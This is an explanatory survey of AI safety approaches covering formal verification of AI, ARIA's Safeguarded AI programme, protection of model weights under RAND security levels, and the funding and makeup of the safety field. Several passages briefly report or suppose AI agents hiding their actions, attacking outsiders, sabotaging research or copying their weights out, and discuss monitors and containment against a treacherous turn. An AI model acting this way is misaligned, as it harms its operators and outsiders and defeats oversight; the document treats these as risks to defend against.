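Tegmark and Omohundro would use neural networks to discover knowledge and methods, then have AI tools rewrite these as ordinary code that a computer can verify, because they do not expect to prove much about large networks directly. They argue that the rewritten code need not be slower than the network, since the advantage of neural networks is how well they learn. But some knowledge may be hard to rewrite. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that a physicist can usually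 program a method for steering a rocket, but not the method he uses to recognise his mother.

The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models has a proof. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A powerful AI may find that way and a malicious one will exploit it, so only systems with a proof are safe.

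The first step concerns whether a proof exists, not whether anyone has found it. A system may be safe even if the shortest proof of its safety is too long to write down. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, but reply that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can fake. That is a good reason to want proofs wherever they are available, but it does not show that every other approach fails. They also assume that a proof about a mathematical description settles what the real machine will do.

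### Is any world model accurate enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that both proposals promise far more than anyone can deliver. One of his arguments is that a guarantee requires a precise model of the system's effects, but the effects that matter most involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model precisely.

Biology supports the last premise. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulation would need the body's starting state as input. Mapping about a millionth of one human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

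Defenders mainly reject the first premise. The town's model gives only a range for the total, without explaining why people switch on their kettles. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people the same way, by having the model allow a whole set of behaviours and the verifier check them all. A reply to Dickson points out that one could prove, without simulating anybody's body, that a DNA machine cannot make certain known pathogens.

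However, wider ranges leave fewer settings that pass. If engineers raise the upper limit on demand from 150 to 170 MW, the plant must produce at least 70 MW instead of 50. Above 180 MW no setting passes, because the plant can't produce more than 80. A town can afford some extra gas, but a chatbot would become useless if its verifier had to allow for everything a reader might do with an answer.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a verifier's model has to include everything that might go wrong. They are more convincing when they say that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit,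 since a regulator can dispute the figure of 150 MW only if somebody has stated it.

### Can anyone specify harm?

The town's specification is exact but leaves out most of what people want from a grid. If the AI could also disconnect customers, it could keep the lines below 100 MW by cutting off a hospital. Engineers could forbid that, but only if they foresaw it. Measures that track harm well in ordinary conditions often stop doing so when a capable system optimises for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. The town's limit works this way, since a load of 60 MW satisfies it no better than a load of 90 MW.

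Proofs can rule out some particular harms, though critics are right that no proof can rule out harm in general, because it has no exact definition. For example, engineers can define a collision and require that the car as a whole avoid one, even though they can't define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. They can also specify that nobody may log in to a computer without the right credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues add that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do. Containment is an exception, since engineers can keep a system off the network without defining harm.

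It is harder to specify that a system must not damage anything else. A comment on Dickson's essay describes a program that sends harmless-looking requests to an online database and accidentally triggers an unknown bug. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of that database and of every other system the program might reach. Steve Omohundro said in the same discussion that his aim was to make infrastructure safe against attack by AI. Under this approach, engineers would verify the database so that no request could break it. This works for machines that engineers can redesign, but it does not protect people from manipulation.

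Even an exact specification involves choices that engineers should not make alone, such as how much risk of a blackout is acceptable and which districts lose power first. Ammann lists this as an open problem and wants the people affected to have a say.

### Does a proof bind the physical world?

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had formally verified that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

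Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that his machine is the one the proof describes. Someone may have changed a circuit, and the user of an online chatbot can't see the machine. He concludes that proofs would need continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys, so that an altered device could no longer pass as genuine. Somebody would still have to inspect the factory, because this protection would help only after the device leaves it.

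Others have doubted whether the laws of physics are settled enough. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought a safety proof might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life. Another participant objected that nobody can derive how water freezes from that theory without relying on measurements. Both can be right. For the town, a revision of physics is a much smaller worry than a faulty meter or a storm that brings down both lines.

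The best reply is to plan for the model to be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues would have a monitor compare the model's predictions with what happens, and hand control to a simpler backup system if they differ. Switching the AI off is not enough, because something still has to control the plant. If demand in the town passed 150 MW, the backup could run the plant at 80 MW until staff took over. The system can also require a new proof every hour, which is easier to produce than a proof covering a whole year. But the monitor depends on its meters, and it has to detect the problem before a line overheats.

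Dickson is right that all this produces an estimate, such as the town's 92%, not a guarantee. The estimate is still more useful than a long record of successful tests, because engineers can see which assumption to improve. If they reduced the hourly risk from one in 100,000 to one in a million, the figure would rise to about 99%.

### Will unproved systems be cheaper?

Vinge's warning about competition also applies here. Proofs take work, and a system allowed to do only what a verifier approves will sometimes do less than an unrestricted one. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher, welcomes verified software in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, but thinks building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

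Dalrymple and colleagues reply that developers can reuse a specification and a verifier for each new AI, whereas they have to repeat a thorough set of tests. The town could replace its AI every month and keep the same specification and verifier. Reuse helps less with a general-purpose assistant, which takes on new tasks for which nobody has written a specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro would make proofs compulsory, much as drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. Every maker of powerful chips would have to build in the checks, because developers would otherwise buy from makers that didn't. This would require international agreement, and in May 2026 Ammann judged that such agreement had become less likely to come in time.

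The work needed to write proofs has become a much weaker objection. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, but people had to check it by reading. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had been leading a project since 2024 to rewrite the proof for Lean, a proof assistant, and expected it to take years. Dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from one researcher. They wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses.

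A larger proof followed a month later. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries, and its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages, written by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff and dozens of AI agents produced a Lean version in 24 days. According to Han's Chinese article *AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code* (2026), 15 people had needed six years to formalize just one of the theorems behind it. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes how the new work also exposed a flaw in a published argument, so the team had to find another route.

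Both projects started from proofs that people had already written, and engineers have no such proofs for their programs. But AI agents have also verified xv6, a small operating-system kernel, so verifying software now takes less labour too.

Dickson had expected AI to help with proving, but he doubted that AI of merely human ability would transform modelling and specification, because experts had already spent millions of hours on the modelling problems and were still far from solving them. The new proofs do not settle that doubt. Fermat's Last Theorem is about numbers, so proving it requires no model of the world. Mathematicians had also already written the theorem in Lean, and a program confirmed that the statement proved matched theirs. An engineer who wants a proof about a power grid needs a model of the grid and has to work out what to prove. Agents can now prove within days that a grid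 is safe according to a given model, but they can't prove that the model includes hazards such as a tree growing next to a power line. Ammann points out that when proofs become plentiful, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to check those with particular care.

People also have to trust the software that checks the proof. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits showed that a bug in Lean could make a nonsensical proof of the same theorem appear correct. The bug was outside the *kernel*, the small core that checks each step of a proof, and the Lean team fixed it within five days. Lean's report on the false proof listed an extra assumption, that the compiler works correctly. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so this bug does not affect it. Buyers of verified software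 should ask for a list of the assumptions its proofs rely on.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, started what was to be the largest public test of these ideas, a programme led by David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has a budget of £59 million. The original plan was to build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, train AI systems to use those tools, and develop applications in areas such as balancing the electricity grid. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work behind a verified "gatekeeper", and so persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only in that way.

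Two of the three parts have since changed. In November 2025 Dalrymple cancelled the main round of funding for specialised AI systems shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so general-purpose models would probably soon have the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It then dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems, though existing projects could finish. The aim had been to demonstrate a safer alternative to offering powerful AI through an open chat service, while it still seemed possible that companies would not release the riskiest systems that way. ARIA concluded that this hope was no longer realistic.

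Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who remains as an adviser, and published the new plan in May 2026. The plan has two parts, tools and applications. For the tools, researchers are developing a common mathematical language for different kinds of system, a database in which many AI agents can build and check proofs at once, and ways for people to review the results. The applications start with cybersecurity. By December, ARIA had committed £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

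Some earlier work on physical systems continues. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. It is now working with companies to test uses of AI.

ARIA attributes the change of direction to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, rather than to the difficulty of modelling the physical world. Still, most of the new money goes to problems where the model is closest to the real thing, since a program's text is exact, unlike a town's demand for electricity. This kind of work has also succeeded before. In an American military research programme a decade ago, verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood expert attacks on real vehicles, among them a helicopter with room for a crew. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027. Ammann still hopes to extend the methods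 to energy, transport and medical devices, but only as the tools mature.

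## Security engineering: protecting models and the machines that run them

Engineers use *safety* to mean protection against unintended harm and *security* to mean protection against deliberate harm. Unlike a storm, a saboteur who wants to bring down a power line picks one that nobody is watching, and comes back another night if he finds a guard there.

If two backup disks are each down one day in 1,000, and they fail independently, both will be down on about one day in a million. This calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who wants the data gone, because the attacker will destroy both disks on the same day.

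Safety and security can also conflict. If an AI agent runs a company's servers, requiring two people to approve a shutdown makes it harder for an intruder to stop the agent, but it also delays an employee who sees the agent deleting files. The company would do better to require two approvals for giving the agent more access and only one for switching it off.

Harm caused by an AI system acting against its operators is not clearly either an accident or an attack. It resembles an accident because nobody has to intend it. But the system may search for a weak point, try again after a failure and hide what it did, as some agents did in 2026, and defences designed for chance failures will not stop that. Engineers have to defend against a system that searches for gaps as they would against an attacker, whether or not it has anything like an intention.

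In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the government announcement quoted in eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

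It is not clear how much the renaming changed. Kyle's department, DSIT (2025), called it a "reset" in a press release, while UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quoted Kyle as promising that the institute's work "won't change". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* interpreted a partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI, which carry security risks of their own.

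The new name still covered harm that AI systems cause by themselves. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister warned that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. AISI saw this in its own tests in July 2026, when agents attacked outsiders.

### Who might attack an AI developer?

Security engineers start with a *threat model*, a statement of what needs protecting, who or what might attack it, and what abilities the attacker might have. Without one, a company can spend millions on guards for its building and still leave its files where anyone can download them.

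The most obvious attackers are outsiders, from hobbyists to criminal gangs, and AI is making them more dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

Insiders, such as employees and contractors, already have access, which they may misuse for money, under threat or out of conviction. They may also just be careless with a password. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, describes how an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April, on the day of its restricted launch, through access the company had given to a contractor.

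States have far more time, money and people than other attackers. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to protect AI against the most capable states. It plans for an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion, and assumes that these people know things that public researchers will not discover for years. States can also blackmail employees or get their own agents hired.

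Finally, the model itself may attack. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model that sabotages research, or tries to copy itself out, as a kind of insider. The comparison is useful but imperfect. A company can test a model in the same situation a thousand times, which it can't do with an employee. But it can't threaten a model with prison, and if one copy is untrustworthy, the others probably are too. The model also needs its weights to run, so it always operates close to what a thief would most want.

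Some models that companies use only internally are riskier than any they sell. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists versions without safeguards, which testers use to see what a model can do, and versions that researchers have trained to misbehave in order to study misbehaviour. Other internal models can access the systems that train their successors. The essay recommends that companies keep an inventory of all internal models, because a minor research version may never go through the tests that would show it needs extra protection.

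A threat model also has to specify what the attackers want. RAND, an American research organisation, concentrated on weights in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because a thief who copies them gets the results of an enormous investment. RAND cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and that running it cost less than a cent per thousand words. A thief pays only the running cost and can also remove the developer's monitoring. RAND counts at least one case in which one of the best models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

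Stolen weights also make other safeguards useless. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, by August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all accepted that their most powerful models might help extremists make biological weapons. Their safety argument depended on filters that block dangerous answers, and on security good enough to stop extremists from getting a copy without the filters.

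### RAND's five security levels

The RAND report introduced five *security levels*, which have become a common way to describe how well a developer protects its weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies. They compiled 38 types of attack in nine groups, ranging from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons, and found evidence of real-world use for the vast majority. The experts scored how feasible each attack was for five categories of attacker, one for each level. The researchers then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it stops.

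| Level | What it should withstand | Some of the measures | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Logins that need more than a password; basic training for staff | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers; outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through a restricted program; approval by several people | 2 |
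| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on output built into the hardware; protected processors | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; formal verification of key hardware | 8 |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND defines SL1 through SL4 as "likely" to stop the attackers they are designed for, but for SL5 it requires only a plausible claim that the level would do so.

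The levels are based on expert judgement, not experiments. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's highest-priority operation. Public evidence can't settle this, because most successful state operations never become known. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to do so.

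A security level describes only how hard it is to steal the model's weights. It doesn't cover whether customers can misuse the model, or what an agent might do with the passwords its operators gave it. An agent can attack another company even when its weights are secure.

The levels don't cover ideas either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes a separate set of five levels for the discoveries that go into a model, which are harder to isolate than weights. An employee can pass some on in a short conversation. The recipient would still need the data and computing power to train a model, so stolen ideas are less immediately useful than stolen weights.

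### Which levels have developers reached?

Developers rarely publish their security level, so outsiders have to estimate it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3, which is not designed to stop states. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, thought most were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Neither estimate is based on an audit.

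Anthropic has adopted some measures from SL4. It allows only approved programs to run on some of its systems and limits how fast data can leave them. It enforces that limit through the network, whereas SL4 requires hardware enforcement. The contractor incident shows that a company can have advanced defences and still fail at basic ones.

The companies' policies are often vague. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, approval by several people, restrictions on outgoing traffic and staff screening, but names no RAND level. Google DeepMind's policy names levels, up to SL4 for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. But *AI companies aren't planning to secure* points out that these are only recommendations and finds no reason to consider the plans credible. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks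 of five leading companies sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

SL3 may be enough for a model that only criminals would want to steal, but some models now interest states too. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI's policy requires additional security for such a model even during development. *Closing the AI Security Gap* had said earlier in the year that details of these measures were vague or missing.

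Security staff from several AI laboratories take part in the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5, the highest security level, by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its first draft, from March 2026, therefore covers what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

The American standards agency NIST is working on the same problem. For a workshop in July, NIST (2026) scheduled talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for the security of AI data centres. A few days after the workshop, it published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which covers the threats to such centres and the gaps in their defences.

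### The main defences

*Least privilege* means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. The server agent, for example, needs permission to restart programs but not to read customer data.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many employees should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted on no more than a few dozen, while others thought such a small number unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's solution is to let researchers use the weights without being able to copy them. A restricted program runs the model on a researcher's questions and returns only the answers.

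*Limits on outgoing data* exploit the large size of model weights. RAND assumed that the best models take up terabytes. At a billion bits per second, a thief needs a little over two hours to copy one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits). At a million bits per second, it takes 93 days, which gives the company time to notice. Lampson's cap on the rate of a leak therefore works much better for model weights than for short secrets.

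A public chatbot has to send out a lot of data to do its job. If it writes a billion words a day, at about six bytes each, any limit on outgoing data must allow six gigabytes a day, or a terabyte in under six months. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits, which some considered extremely useful and others both ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Because a chatbot must send so much, a limit will probably do more for a research cluster, whose results mostly stay inside, than for a service with millions of users.

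Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in isolated "enclaves" inside a larger network that has no outside connection. They would physically limit the data that can leave an enclave, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. This rule might make it impossible to train one model at several sites at once, because the sites must exchange so much data. AI models would run any research experiments outside the enclaves.

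*Protected hardware* guards model weights while they are in use. A company can encrypt weights in storage or in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt them to use them, and whoever controls the machine can then read them. *Confidential computing* makes the weights readable only inside a protected part of the hardware, so other software on the machine can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, though it was not ready for use in 2024.

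Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of their protection, and manufacturers do not claim that their chips withstand physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to get data out. Chip makers need years to add security features, so laboratories have to request them far in advance.

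*Two-person approval* requires two people to approve critical operations, such as exporting a model's weights, so an attacker has to corrupt or deceive both. The rule achieves little if the second person approves everything without checking, or if both approvers are copies of the same AI model.

### How much do extra layers help?

Engineers combine these measures because any one of them may fail, an approach called *defence in depth*. Suppose an attacker has to get through three layers, each of which fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is 0.01³, or one in a million.

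Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all three layers at once, such as the theft of an administrator's password that works everywhere. The probability of this shared cause is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. The remaining failures, 0.9% for each layer, disable all three only if they coincide by chance, which adds less than one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a thousand, roughly a thousand times higher than before.

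Adding layers barely improves this figure. Eight independent layers, the number RAND requires for SL5, would all fail together once in 10¹⁶ attempts, but with the shared password they would still fail about once in a thousand. The company would gain much more by giving each layer its own password. Similarly, Thiergart and colleagues want data sent between sites to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data.

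In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) applies the safety engineering of nuclear power stations to AI. A reactor's design limits the chain reaction, and emergency rods stop it if it starts to run away. If both fail, backup systems limit the damage, and a concrete containment building and distance from large cities reduce the effects of whatever escapes. Chernobyl had no containment building, and at Fukushima the meltdown also affected the spent fuel, which was stored inside the reactor building. Turchin's counterparts for AI are a design that fails safely, monitors that detect when the system starts to turn against its owners, isolation from the outside world, and ways to stop a system that has escaped.

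Turchin calculates that if 30 weak measures each fail 90% of the time, all of them will fail together only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). This assumes that the failures are independent, and Turchin acknowledges a reason to doubt that. Unlike radiation behind concrete, a capable AI might look for a way around its container. The ability that gets it past one barrier will probably help with the next, which would give the failures a shared cause.

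Turchin therefore expects layers to help against AI of roughly human ability but not against a superintelligence, and recommends using very capable systems as rarely as possible. If each use has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses without one is about 90%.

### A weakness in the mathematics

Encryption devices from different suppliers have different bugs, but they may rely on the same mathematics. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

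Much of this cryptography depends on problems that people believe are hard, such as recovering two large primes from their product. Nobody has published a practical way to do this for 300-digit primes or proved that none exists. Engineers trust such problems because experts have tried for decades to solve them and failed.

The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but are not an immediate threat to the public. The newer *post-quantum* standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, thought the announcement strongly suggested that no collapse of cryptography was imminent. Both companies evidently still consider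 the problem urgent, since they now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

Several defences of model weights depend on cryptography. Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit between sites. Digital signatures let a processor check which programs it may run, and let a protected chip prove that it is genuine. If these defences all use the same flawed mathematics, they can fail together even if they looked independent. Outsiders cannot tell whether the new weaknesses affect any of these defences until the companies or the government name the algorithms.

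Formal verification would not have prevented this, because a proof that a program carries out an encryption algorithm correctly doesn't show that the algorithm is hard to break. Upgrading the encryption later only partly helps, since a spy who has already recorded encrypted data can keep it until there is a way to read it.

The new standards also rest on assumptions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and had improved the attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use, and researchers test proposals like HAWK to find such flaws before anyone relies on them. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there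 could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world is only now moving to new standards, unless AI undermines all of the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on.

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that other laboratories could make similar discoveries. Developers also have to be able to replace an algorithm quickly. They used to judge how long an algorithm would stay secure partly by how slowly human experts were making progress against it, but that is a poor guide once AI systems are also looking for weaknesses.

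### What strong security costs

Strong security slows research. Under the SL5 draft, engineers would have to test and sign every program before it could run near the weights, so a researcher who now tries ten small changes in a morning would have to wait for each one. RAND would not let staff at SL5 connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical service. Staff with the most sensitive access would also have to accept thorough background checks, intensive monitoring and restrictions after they leave.

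*Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that companies will not adopt security plans that ignore these burdens, and advises companies to ask their staff what they need. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that monitoring methods from ordinary office networks may not keep up with the amount of data in an AI data centre. Stopping the machines to deal with an intruder also wastes expensive computing time.

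A laboratory that accepts all these measures may fall behind one that doesn't, as Vinge warned about safety rules in general. The SL5 Task Force proposes preparing the buildings and chips now and imposing the strictest rules only when a model needs them. This postpones much of the burden, but it works only if the laboratory recognises when to impose those rules and nobody steals the model before then.

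Security also conflicts with openness. When a developer publishes a model's weights, university researchers can study them and small companies can adapt them, but protecting the developer's own copy then achieves nothing. RAND therefore recommends considering, before publication, whether a model's risks justify controlling access. Protecting ideas would restrict openness further, because researchers would have to publish less and talk less freely with colleagues elsewhere, even about methods that make models safer. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims.

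The highest security levels could also concentrate power. They require shielded buildings, special chips and staff with experience of foreign intelligence services. If governments made SL5 compulsory for the most capable models, only a few companies could afford to run them, and everyone else would have to use them on those companies' terms. RAND thinks SL5 will probably require government help, which would tie the companies more closely to one state.

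Weaker security would not spread this power fairly, because the most skilled thieves would get the weights. But defences against theft also strengthen the control of the people who lawfully control a model, and do not prevent them from misusing it. Two-person approval could restrict a company's executives as well as its engineers, if the executives cannot waive the rule or choose an obedient second person.

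## Who does the work, who pays and what critics say

An AI company usually decides whether its model is safe enough to release on the advice of its own researchers. Universities, nonprofits and governments employ safety researchers too, but those researchers often need a company's permission to study its newest models, and some of the nonprofits' money comes from investors in those companies. Anyone relying on the field's findings therefore has reason to ask who produced them and what those people stood to lose.

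### Employers and funders

Researchers inside an AI company can study a model before its release and can sometimes change how the company trains it. Academics are freer to choose what they study, but mostly work with publicly available models. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and found that 71% worked in universities. The true share may be lower, because the team recruited mainly from attendees of one conference who had published research or held a senior position.

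Nonprofits do much of the outside testing. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced models, had about 35 employees in September 2026 (Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). In August, it reported that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, a lot for an organisation of that size.

Governments started later and on a smaller scale. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compared the institutes that Britain, the United States and Japan had set up. Britain's had dozens of researchers and about £100 million to last until 2030, while the American one had about a dozen staff and $10 million for 2024/25. None of the three had the power to regulate. They worked closely with the companies, which made their tests possible but led some analysts to doubt the institutes' impartiality.

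Company funding is now larger. In September 2026, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up independent evaluation. That averages at least $200 million a year each, twenty times the American institute's 2024/25 budget. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, the technology it will help to evaluate.

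Some donations also come from people with a financial stake in the industry. Gyges describes Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as the main funder of nonprofit work on AI, and says that Coefficient's own main funders are investors in Anthropic. Guggenheim reported in *AI & Tech Brief* in July 2026 that newly rich employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for causes to support. If they choose AI safety, the field could grow quickly, but more of its budget would depend on the value of the companies it examines.

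### How large is the field?

The most detailed recent count is of papers, in Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They collected 102,329 papers that 12 conferences published between 2020 and 2025. They then listed 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, which includes work on fairness, accountability and the social effects of automated decisions. They kept the papers that used at least one of these terms and used a language model to remove those that belonged to neither field, which left 6,442. Papers that matched only safety terms counted as "pure" safety, and papers that matched both lists counted as mixed.

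The answer depends heavily on which of these papers count:

| What counts as AI safety | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with safety terms only | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| All papers with safety terms, including mixed ones | 3,483 | 3.4% |
| All papers in safety or ethics | 6,442 | 6.3% |

Three of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics, safety or security, which pushes these shares up. But Roytburg and Miller left out work that no conference had peer-reviewed, and AI companies publish much of their safety research on their own websites. The collection also lacks the 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences because they were not yet available.

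In the collection, 9,634 people wrote only on safety, but just 1,233 of them had two or more papers. The rest may have been students who moved on, or colleagues who helped with a single experiment. Another 2,328 people with at least two papers had written on both subjects. The number of repeat authors working on safety is therefore between about 1,200 and 3,600, depending on how many of this second group are counted as safety researchers. These figures cover everyone who published over more than five years, rather than people now employed in the field, and they leave out anyone who tests models or advises governments without publishing at conferences.

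### Two communities that seldom write together

Roytburg and Miller studied how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They built a network linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and calculated the share of links that join people from the same field.

Of the co-authorship links, 83.1% were between researchers in the same field. The two groups are similar in size, so the figure would have been about half if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field. It was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the total because a link between the fields is counted in both groups' figures but only once in the total. The links between the fields also depend on a small number of papers and people. About 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of these links, and without the 400 best-connected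 authors, the share of links within a field rises to 90.7%.

The study shows that specialists mostly write with others in their own field, but the "schism" it describes may be less complete than the word suggests. About half of repeat authors (51%) had written on both subjects. The three percentages fit together if every co-authorship link joins two specialists, so the calculation seems to have left out authors who had written on both or assigned them to one side. However, a single term from the other list is enough to make an author "mixed", which exaggerates how many people work in both fields. Co-authorship also doesn't show what researchers read.

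Part of the separation comes from the safety field's origins among philosophers and small institutes worried about superintelligence. Many early members belonged to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good, and some of its followers consider protecting the distant future a moral priority. In the ethnography *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Ahmed and co-authors studied how people in these circles recruit one another and come to share beliefs. They looked at career advice, web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Bo and colleagues cite this study among criticisms that such ties make people in the field think too much alike and shut out outsiders.

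A close community can help a young field, and this one was willing to study a problem that most computer scientists ignored. But its members may check one another's work too gently. Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers found no independent checks, and only one paper that met a basic standard of openness about its methods and materials.

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles that conferences, funders and laboratories could enforce. It includes a procedure for withholding details that would help an attacker. A laboratory that adopted the code alone would look worse for reporting its failures than a rival that kept quiet, so Navaie expects that institutions will have to adopt it together.

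### Research on people

Bo and colleagues examined another habit of the field, studying AI systems much more often than the people who use them. Their 93 respondents were 32 technical researchers, 26 who study AI in its social setting, 25 who work on governance and 10 who work on ethics. The team also interviewed 17 people.

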